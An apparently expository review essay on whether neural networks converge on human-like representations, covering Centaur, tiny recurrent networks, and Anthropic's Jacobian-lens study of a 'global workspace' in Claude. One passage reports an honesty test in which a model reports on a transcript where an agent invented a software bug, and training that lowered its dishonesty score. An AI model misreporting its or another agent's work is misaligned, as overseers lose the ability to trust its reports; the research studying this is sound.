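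*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks also agree on a larger structure, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result adds little to the neighbour test. The best-supported claim at present is that capable networks group items similarly at a coarse scale.

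### Agreement among networks and agreement with people

These comparisons are only between networks, so they don't show whether the networks classify images as people do. For example, two networks can both classify the cat with elephant skin as an elephant, even though people call it a cat.

Networks can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their agreement must come from shared architecture, shared inputs or the measure itself. Human data is another possible source, because people wrote the captions and chose many of the labels that networks learn from. A vision network and a language model may therefore group cars together partly because people do.

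*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) is more favourable, calling the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and including the human brain in that claim, though it says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if capable models and brains share one representation of reality, the factors that make models more alike, such as size and competence, should also make them more like brains. For vision, the results of Linsley and colleagues count against this prediction, because the most accurate networks matched primates less well than some less accurate ones did.

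A direct test would add people to the neighbour comparison. Researchers could show volunteers an image and ask which of two others is more like it, using cases where many networks agree. Some of these cases should be ones where shape and texture suggest different answers. If people agree with the networks on ordinary photographs but not on these cases, the networks share a strategy that differs from the human one.

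## Centaur, a language model trained on human choices

Most of the vision networks learned to label images, so any likeness to people was a by-product. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) aimed for that likeness directly by training a language model, Centaur, to predict volunteers' choices in psychology experiments.

### Ten million choices as text

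Psych-101, Centaur's training data, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. The team rewrote each experiment as text by hand. Each record gives the instructions, followed by one participant's session, trial by trial. In a task about planting trees, for example, each trial describes a tree, gives the key the participant pressed, and reports the points that followed.

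Centaur started as Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. The researchers froze its weights and trained a small addition to each layer, which in effect replaces a grid of weights W with W + cL₁L₂. L₁ is eight columns wide and L₂ is eight rows high, so the additions contain just 0.15 percent as many weights as the original model. During training, the researchers scored Centaur only on its predictions of the participants' choices, not on the rest of the text.

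Psychologists already had models for many of these tasks. Each is a small theory with a few adjustable numbers. In a "bandit" task, people choose repeatedly between options that pay off at different rates. The Rescorla–Wagner model assumes that they keep a running value V for each option and update it after every reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets how much one result changes an option's value. The probability of choosing option 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂))), where β sets how closely choices follow the values. Suppose both values start at 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 2.5. If option 1 gives a reward of 1, its value rises to 0.75, and the probability of choosing it again is 65 percent.

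### New people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. To score a model, they took the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a participant made, then averaged the results. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
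|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On new participants, Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its average score corresponds to a typical probability of 64 percent for the choice a person made, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models. The other three experiments were not in the training data. The story test replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Another test used a bandit task with three options, while Psych-101 included bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model for that test had been fitted to a two-option task, and it scored little better than the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options.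 Much of Centaur's lead on that test is therefore due to how poorly the cognitive model transferred from two options to three.

The comparison on new participants also favours Centaur somewhat. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, but here each cognitive model used the same parameters for everyone. Centaur, however, can pick up a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the record.

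Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on choices had made Centaur's activations more like brain activity. They used linear probes to predict brain scans of 94 people, each of whom had made 300 choices in a task where one choice affects the next. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's did. In a second set of scans, from five people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher, and the difference was not significant at any single layer. The first result suggests that training added information relevant to the task but, like the brain-prediction scores for vision networks, it does not show that Centaur and the brain compute that information in the same way.

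The paper's central claim is that Centaur "can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Binz and colleagues call it a foundation model of human cognition, but they describe turning it into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note that an earlier preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition.

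### Removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses a task's instructions, which human participants must read to know what to do. They took the four tasks on which Centaur matched people best and changed the text in three ways. One version left out the instructions, another replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, and the third removed everything except the participant's choices.

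Centaur's predictions got worse in every condition, so it uses the surrounding text. But it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading instruction, and on two tasks with only the list of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

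The results are good evidence that Centaur gets much of its accuracy from earlier choices. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because Centaur is trained to predict a participant's choices rather than do the task itself. If the record shows someone pressing other keys despite an instruction to always press J, a sensible observer would stop expecting J. A fairer test would also give the altered instructions to volunteers and check whether Centaur's choices change as theirs do. Richardson and colleagues cite research in which slightly rewording a task changed its meaning for people but not for the model.

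### Memory and speed

Jeffrey Bowers, who led the critique of vision networks, tested whether Centaur has basic human limits. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. Bowers also got it to respond in a "superhuman" 1 millisecond. Centaur presumably wrote that time as part of its output, since its actual speed depends on the computer running it.

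The memory result follows from Centaur's architecture. Attention can read every earlier token in the prompt, so the digits stay available, whereas a person has to hold them in mind. If Psych-101 had included many people failing to recall long lists, Centaur would probably have learned to fail at similar lengths. But it would be imitating the human limit only in its output, and a probe might still find the "forgotten" digits in its activations.

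Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value Psych-101 as a resource but argue that Centaur has not been severely tested on the particular effects that psychological theories try to explain. They add that even a version with human limits would not obviously teach psychologists anything, because a model can predict behavior without explaining it.

### Predicting a choice and producing a session

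When Centaur predicts a choice, its input includes what the real participant did on every earlier trial. Namazova and colleagues asked what happens when the input contains Centaur's own earlier choices instead.

A rule can predict a person's choices accurately without behaving like that person when it generates choices. Suppose option 1 pays better for the first 50 trials and option 2 for the next 50. A participant takes five trials to notice the change, so they choose option 1 on trials 1 to 55 and option 2 on the rest. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But when the rule generates a session by itself, it repeats its first choice 100 times, regardless of which option pays better.

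Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur 32 times on a task like this, in which the better option gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Centaur had predicted the comparison data better than Llama had, but when it produced its own sessions, it adapted less clearly than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data came from a Rescorla–Wagner simulation, so this test does not directly measure how much Centaur's behavior differs from people's.

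The other two tests used human data. In the horizon task, participants make four choices that the experimenter dictates, then either one or six free ones. People explore more when they have six free choices, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not show this difference when it did the task itself, although the task was in its training data. The other test was a card-sorting task that was not in the training data, in which participants have to discover an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones substantially more often than people did.

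Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur succeeded on the horizon task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78, with similar levels of exploration. Earnings can be similar even when patterns of choice differ from trial to trial, but the two teams also seem to disagree about exploration itself. Applying both analyses to the same simulated sessions would help explain why.

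In another test, Centaur predicted choices in economic games made either by people or by an artificial agent with matched statistics. It correctly predicted 64 percent of the people's choices and 35 percent of the agent's. Human volunteers in the original study had also found the agent harder to predict. This suggests that Centaur has learned something specific to human behaviour, even if it cannot always reproduce that behaviour unaided.

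### Can a model without a proposed mechanism explain cognition?

Orr and colleagues would object even if Centaur had passed every test. They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms in cognitive terms, such as how memories fade or how rewards strengthen actions. Centaur's makers propose no such mechanisms. On this view, better predictions could bring Centaur closer to a unified model of behaviour, but they wouldn't make it a theory of cognition.

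Orr and colleagues support this by considering what a theory rules out. Soar and ACT-R, two long-established computer models of the mind's general workings, could not fit results in which people's memories became easier to recall over time, or in which people remembered long lists better than short ones. They think Centaur could reproduce such results, and probably any data with enough statistical regularity. That is plausible for the training method. The finished model is less flexible, as its poor predictions of the artificial agent show, but this limit came from its training data rather than from a principle anyone can state.

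They also question whether Centaur and the participants did the same tasks. People in the original experiments often saw pictures and responded under time pressure, while Centaur read a written description. Nobody in the Centaur project gave the text versions to people. This is a serious gap even for a claim of weak equivalence, but researchers could close it by testing volunteers on some of the text versions.

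Centaur could still contribute to an explanation, despite the argument from missing mechanisms. It has a mechanism, since its layers compute each prediction in definite steps, but nobody has described that mechanism in terms that psychologists could test. Binz and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to look for hypotheses about how people represent knowledge. Any mechanism found this way would still need to be tested on people.

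*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, April 2026) makes a narrower argument. It describes an "ascription fallacy", in which someone explains a machine's behaviour with a theory of human behaviour because the machine matches human performance. This mistake is easy to make with Centaur. The model was trained to agree with human choices, so its agreement is unsurprising and does not establish the mechanism behind it. Similar brain-prediction scores could arise simply because the model and the person are doing the same task.

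Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to reproduce Centaur's results with other language models. These models were not trained on the two-step decision task that Binz and colleagues used for the brain scans, but were given retrieved information about its structure. Da Pelo and colleagues report that these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, with some of the differences not statistically significant, and that models without task-specific training also matched brain activity closely. This makes it harder to attribute Centaur's success on that task to its training on human data. It does not show that Centaur's mechanism differs from the human one, because the other models might also use the human mechanism.

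Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. They also summarise a 2026 study by Rmus and colleagues that compared measures of how people and machines work through tasks. Centaur behaved more like people than current AI agents did, but could still be told apart from them. Training a model directly on these measures made it more human-like on the training tasks, but not much more so on new ones.

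### What an accurate predictor is good for

Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein without modelling how it folds, and a reliable artificial participant could likewise help psychologists try out experiments.

A good predictor can also show how much an existing theory misses. People's choices are partly random, so a psychologist whose model fails on a third of trials may not know whether a better theory could predict any of them. If Centaur predicts some of those choices correctly, the psychologist's model has left out something that can be explained.

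Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated as good or bad. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to describe what participants were doing. One of its answers was that people choose the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study. On a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra adjustable numbers, where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

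They then looked at ten choices that Centaur had predicted much better than the formula. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. So people were not using reliability only for ties. The team replaced the strict rule with a blend, in which each expert's weight is

σ × reliability weight + (1 − σ) × 1

The reliability weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and σ sets how much they matter. If only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B, then A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.25σ. Someone with σ above 0.8 therefore leans towards A, and everyone else leans towards B. Anybody can read the new formula, and it scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

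This is the best argument for Centaur, and it holds even if Centaur doesn't think like a person. The explanation is in the new formula, and Centaur helped the researchers find where the previous formula failed. The test is weaker than it looks, because the team scored the new formula on the same participants whose choices had suggested it, so the formula still needs to be tested on new participants.

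*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) takes the idea further by having AI agents develop theories from experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then test the theories on ten human experiments. As the title indicates, such theories can generalise to people. Given the results of Namazova and colleagues, a theory built on Centaur's choices might describe only Centaur, so the human experiments are essential.

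### Networks with one to four units

Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar took almost the opposite approach in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025). (Ji-An and Mattar also worked on Centaur.) They trained recurrent networks with just one to four units to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. These networks often beat the standard cognitive models and matched much larger networks.

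A network with one unit carries a single number from trial to trial. In a task with two options and a reward that is either given or not, only four events are possible on each trial. A researcher can therefore draw four curves, each showing how one of those events changes the number from any starting value. Together, the curves describe everything the network remembers and learns. The same kind of plot gives straight lines for the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which a reward of 1, for instance, changes the chosen option's value V by α(1 − V). If the network's curve bends, the network is using a different rule, which the researcher can write down and test.

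As with Centaur, a good fit does not prove that a person follows the same rule. But an experimenter can use a readable rule to predict the person's choices on new sequences of rewards, and can choose sequences for which the candidate rules make different predictions. A network with four units is narrower in scope than Centaur, though, because it cannot process the instructions for 160 different experiments.

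Centaur shows the difference between copying human choices and sharing the process behind them more clearly than the earlier language models do. Its makers trained it to imitate people, so its human-like choices did not arise independently, but the match doesn't show how it produces them. An interchange intervention could begin to test that. With the Rescorla–Wagner settings above, a person who has just won on option 1 should choose it again 65 percent of the time, and one who has just lost should do so 35 percent of the time. Suppose researchers found the activations where Centaur represents an option's value, and copied them from a run on a winning record into a run on a losing one. The predicted probability of choosing option 1 again should then rise from about 35 to 65 percent. If it did, Centaur would be using value as the theory describes, but psychologists would still have to show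 that people do.

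## The workspace found inside Claude

Centaur is a language model trained on human data to choose as people do. Researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude for a human-like arrangement that nobody had tried to put there. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which tries to explain why people can talk about and reason with only a small part of what their brains are doing.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, trace global workspace theory to Bernard Baars. He argued in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely independently. Most of this work stays unconscious. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace and becomes available to all the processors, so that the person can put it into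 words, keep it in mind or use it in an unfamiliar task. The workspace can hold only a little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop a version of the theory in which neurons with long-range connections broadcast the workspace's contents to the processors.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude had developed a structure with several of the functions of a global workspace. Their claims are about which information the model can report and reason with, and which it uses only for routine processing. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

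### The Jacobian lens

The theory links the workspace to speech, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They found these with a tool called the Jacobian lens.

1. They run the model on a piece of text and choose a layer and a token.
2. They calculate how a tiny change in each number of the residual stream at that point would change each number of the stream at the end of the model, both at that token and at every later one. Mathematicians call this table of rates a Jacobian.
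3. They repeat this for other tokens and for 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, then average the tables. This gives one table, J, for each layer.
4. To read a new activation h, they multiply it by J and pass the result to the model's own final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

In symbols,

J = average of ∂(final stream at token t′) / ∂(stream at this layer at token t), with t′ ≥ t

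readout = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the grid of weights in the final step, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging across texts separates a concept from how the model uses it in a particular sentence. In a question about legs, a nudge towards "spider" also makes "eight" more likely. Few other texts contain such a question, so this effect almost disappears from the average. The effect on the word "spider" remains because it recurs wherever the model might mention the animal.

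The logit lens, an older method, applies the model's final step directly to a middle layer, and its readouts are mostly noise in the earlier layers. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer without the steps that lead to it. On a question that required the model to work out "Mars" and then "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but this isn't a drawback because it is meant to find the steps before the answer.

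The same calculation gives each token its own direction in the residual stream. The J-space is the set of activations made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without that limit, the J-space would include every activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions. In the earlier two-neuron example, we can reach any point on the plane by adding positive amounts of two of the three directions for cat, car and tree. If we could use only one direction for each point, we could reach only the points on three lines from the centre.

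The J-space part of an activation is the point closest to it that such a sum can reach, and it accounts for at most about 10 percent of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers by depth from 0 to 100. Readouts are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, correspond to abstract concepts from about layer 38 to layer 92, and correspond to the next token after that.

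### Concepts that stay out of the answer

In a first test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions the activations contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "Rugby". This is unsurprising, because they had defined the directions by their effect on words.

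In a harder test, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens, from the model's activations after prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. The J-space part of a vector typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of its variation. When the researchers swapped concepts using only this part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Using only the remaining part, at the same strength, achieved this in 5 percent, and even that small effect disappeared when they held the relevant lens readings at their normal values. The model's reports therefore depend on a small part of what it represents about a concept.

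The researchers also told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model copied the sentence as usual, but partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in several layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". These concepts did not appear without the instruction.

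These results are weaker evidence of deliberate control than they seem. The concept appeared in the J-space almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it, with no instruction to think about it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but calling it irrelevant reduced its presence. The arithmetic example is stronger evidence because the model had to calculate the seven.

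An instruction also seems to affect the J-space more than the rest of the activation. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. A separate probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, responded to real Python but barely changed with the instruction.

### Hidden steps in reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swaps produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

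Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, by about 17 percent of its depth. This suggests that the "spider" swap did not simply change the answer directly, as it would if the "spider" direction already contained a little "eight". In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers in Opus 4.5.

The J-space can also hold a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and ended the next line with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had been using the planned ending to choose what led up to it.

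If many parts of the model read the same workspace, replacing one concept there should change the answers to many different questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the workspace while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. Country swaps succeeded 42 times out of 48, while number swaps never did at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens directions for number words do not match how it represents them.

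### Spanish on the page, French in the workspace

Global workspace theory also predicts that routine processing can continue without the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
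| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the passage contained a French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task, so the name's presence in the J-space did not mean that the model was using it.

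The researchers made this swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still have read the language from the unchanged passage when continuing it. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude counts the characters in a line to break lines at the right width. While it was only continuing a text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65 (an exact swap would have given 66). When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The same count can evidently guide routine writing from outside the J-space and enter the J-space when a question requires it.

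The researchers then removed the J-space's main contents by deleting the ten strongest lens directions at each token in a band of layers, sparing words the model was already likely to say next. When they did this across the most layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most predictions of the next word in ordinary text changed much less. The model was almost as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding an answer in a passage, but its summaries, analogies, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read them back.

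This supports a division of labour, though the classification of tasks as flexible or automatic depends partly on the results. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in a language model, but admit they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. If an ablation determines which tasks count as automatic, it cannot also confirm that automatic tasks bypass the workspace. The Spanish and line-length experiments are better tests because they use the same information in tasks whose demands differ in a way that can be stated beforehand.

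The weights show that many parts of the model can read the J-space. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but hardly amplify the output directions of single neurons. A small group of attention heads also carries J-space contents from one token to another. In one test, the researchers added a concept such as "lightning" to the activations and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. Silencing heads from this group, 1 percent of all heads in these layers, reduced correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, while silencing random heads did not. Silencing the J-space heads changed the most likely next token in ordinary text at only 5 percent of positions.

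### What later training adds

A company first trains a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then turns it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Claude's base model already had a J-space, and post-training changed what appeared in it.

In one comparison, a user wrote that their pain had gone after a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol). While the assistant model was still reading the message, the lens showed "safe" when the dose was 1,000 milligrams and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000. In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The two models wrote similar replies, but the assistant model had begun to assess the danger before its turn to answer. The researchers found the same tendency in small sets of prompts about hazards and bereavement.

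They also compared how the two models responded when told to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept appeared in both models. Words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93 percent of trials in the assistant model and 17 percent in the base model, and "damn" appeared on 82 percent and 30 percent. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. These words might indicate that the model monitors its own failure, but suppression failed on nearly every trial, so they could also be a response to the instruction itself. Gurnee and colleagues call their interpretation speculative for a similar reason.

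In another experiment, the researchers deliberately changed the J-space. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the case. They trained it only on these reflections, then tested it on other tasks without asking for any. In one test, the model had to report on its work after an earlier part of the transcript showed that an agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the J-space. Deleting the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score unchanged. In a second test, deletion reversed only part of the improvement. At least in the first test, training the model to state ethical principles when asked also changed how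 it behaved when it wasn't asked, and this change depended on the words that the lens had revealed.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Anthropic published Dehaene and Naccache's assessment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of reviews that it had invited. They discussed drafts with Anthropic in May and June, and some of the final experiments answer their objections. (Dehaene discloses that he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft.)

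They see close parallels in three functions. A person can report what is in the workspace, and the model can report what is in the J-space. The workspace and the J-space each contain only a small part of the information the system processes. Many other processes can use this information, so one swap can affect several kinds of answer. They also think reports may be unreliable in both cases, citing the earlier finding that Claude misreports how it adds.

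The physical arrangements differ much more. In the brain, loops between regions keep the workspace's contents active. A transformer has no such loops and passes each token through its layers only once. Successive layers can serve some of the same function, as in the loop-free twins that He and colleagues built, and the model can also write a word and read it back. But the model is inactive when it has nothing to process, whereas the brain stays active at rest. Because it has attention, the model also doesn't need to keep earlier information active, as with Centaur's recall of digits.

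Dehaene and Naccache expect the human workspace to have dedicated neurons with long connections. The J-space's directions instead run across ordinary units that also carry information outside the J-space, much like the overlapping features in superposition. Dehaene and Naccache regard this difference as important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have the same functions.

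Their other two objections led to new analyses. One concerned ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the human workspace. When a stimulus is just strong enough to notice, brain activity tends to go one way or the other instead of settling in between. The first draft contained no evidence of this in Claude, so Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". If A and B are the embeddings, the mixture is

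(1 − α)B + αA

where α runs from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the mixture. From around layer 38, they stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other as α increased. With an evenly balanced mixture, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

The experiment brings the model closer to the theory, but Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The part of the activation outside the J-space also settled on one country, only slightly later and less sharply, so a sudden choice could come from a workspace or from a network that sorts an odd input into a familiar category. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model images at different levels of contrast and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier activity rises gradually.

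Dehaene and Naccache's remaining doubt was about capacity. The J-space usually has about 25 active directions, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. However, several directions can belong to one idea. After the model had read only "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the researchers gave it long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present in all the workspace layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. With a list of related words, nearly the whole category appeared, including words the model had not read yet. Dehaene and Naccache therefore revised their description to say that the workspace holds a small number of coherent ideas, though six words spread over many layers are not clearly the same as six items in a person's memory.

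Doing two things at once also caused interference, as it does in people. The result of a silent calculation appeared near the top of the lens in 95 percent of trials when it was the only task and in 72 percent when the model also had to think about a concept. Thinking about two concepts caused little interference. Dehaene and Naccache call the interference moderate and say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

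### Tests borrowed from neuroscience

One test asks people to avoid an obvious response, which seems to require conscious control more than giving it does. Gurnee and colleagues adapted it by describing croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asking the model to name either the country the description suggested or a different one. After they removed "France" from the early workspace layers, the model could still name the country, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing another country instead had a much smaller effect. The early-layer result is hard to attribute to general damage, because the model could still do the simpler task. In the late layers, removing "France" just made the model less likely to say it in either task.

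Another proposed test is based on conditioning experiments. People can learn to associate two overlapping signals without being aware of the connection, but according to the theory they need awareness when the signals are a second or two apart. For Claude, the first word of a sequence could determine the last, so that "violin" always led to "river", with a varying number of words between them. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space makes Claude worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words are adjacent. Even if these results hold up, they won't show that the J-space keeps "violin" active throughout the gap, because Claude can attend directly to the earlier word at any distance.

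A third test uses patterns such as AAAAB. The final B breaks the run of As, and even a sleeping brain can respond to that. But if AAAAB has occurred many times, the larger pattern predicts the B, and Dehaene and Naccache say that people must be conscious to use that pattern. Removing the J-space should then harm the model's predictions that depend on the whole sequence but spare those based on neighbouring items. Dehaene and Naccache also want to know whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

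### An outside check on an open model

Neel Nanda reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He reports replicating its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, so the main effects are not limited to Claude. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful but incomplete access to it. He is less sure about the more detailed claims about structure, some of which may not apply to other models, and he gives no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

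Nanda also examined a simpler explanation of how models answer two-step questions. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction and produce "Paris" without first identifying France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But in Qwen, Nanda found some prompts where the two swaps worked about equally well, so a model may use a separate intermediate step for some questions and a shortcut for others. He found the planned rhyme and the ordered steps of the calculation harder to account for with a simpler explanation.

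His team also has preliminary evidence that Qwen uses Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean" when it processes ambiguous sentences. If confirmed, a word in the J-space may stand for an operation the model is performing as well as a topic.

### Human text, a useful arrangement or the lens

Claude may have absorbed this arrangement from human writing. Its training text contains many descriptions of people keeping things in mind, reasoning in words and failing to suppress a thought, which could well explain why "damn" appeared after an instruction not to think of a bridge. It is harder to see how text would teach a network to keep the length of a line out of the J-space until someone asks for it, since writers do not describe how they divide such information between mental processes. But human minds produced the text, and predicting it may reward a model for keeping track of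 a few topics at a time, as the writers did.

Dehaene and Naccache favour convergence, suggesting that a global workspace may be a "universal computational solution" for systems that have to reuse intermediate results flexibly. A shared format is useful because one part of a network can write a result once and many others can read it. Nanda adds a reason why the format might resemble words. The parts of a network have to use the same direction for each concept, but almost any direction would work. Since the model sometimes has to output the word for a concept, training may repeatedly push the shared direction towards the one that produces that word.

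The base model also has a J-space, so assistant training did not create the arrangement. But the base model had learned from human text too, so we cannot tell whether the arrangement arose by convergence or was copied from that text.

The lens may have shaped the result. It can find only concepts that have a token, so finding words in the J-space is not evidence about how Claude thinks. An image-like or numerical workspace could exist outside the J-space, and the failed number swaps may be a sign of one. In some layers, MLPs also amplified certain sparse-autoencoder features more than they amplified lens directions, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the lens captures only part of the true workspace. But the definition of the lens does not require directions for "Spanish" to affect an inference about currency without affecting the writing of Spanish, and the abrupt choice between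 two countries also appeared in a measurement that did not use the lens.

Convergence is the most plausible explanation for the split between shared and routine information, but the evidence for it is indirect. The clearest test would use models that have never encountered human language. Researchers could invent a world of objects and relations, describe it in arbitrary symbols, and train one model on many kinds of question that reuse the same intermediate facts. A second model would see the same symbols, but each intermediate fact would serve only one kind of question. Researchers could then build a lens from each model's own output symbols and repeat the swaps. If convergence is right, the first model should develop shared directions that affect many answers but not routine continuation, and the second should be less likely to. A failure to find this in small models would be weak evidence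 against convergence, since nobody has yet established how the J-space depends on model size.

To test the influence of the lens, researchers need a search that does not start from words. They could pick out directions that many later components read, swap them between inputs, and only then check whether they match the lens. If many widely used directions have no corresponding word, the workspace is broader than the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models that produce images may develop a visual part of the workspace, which researchers could look for with a lens built from image outputs.

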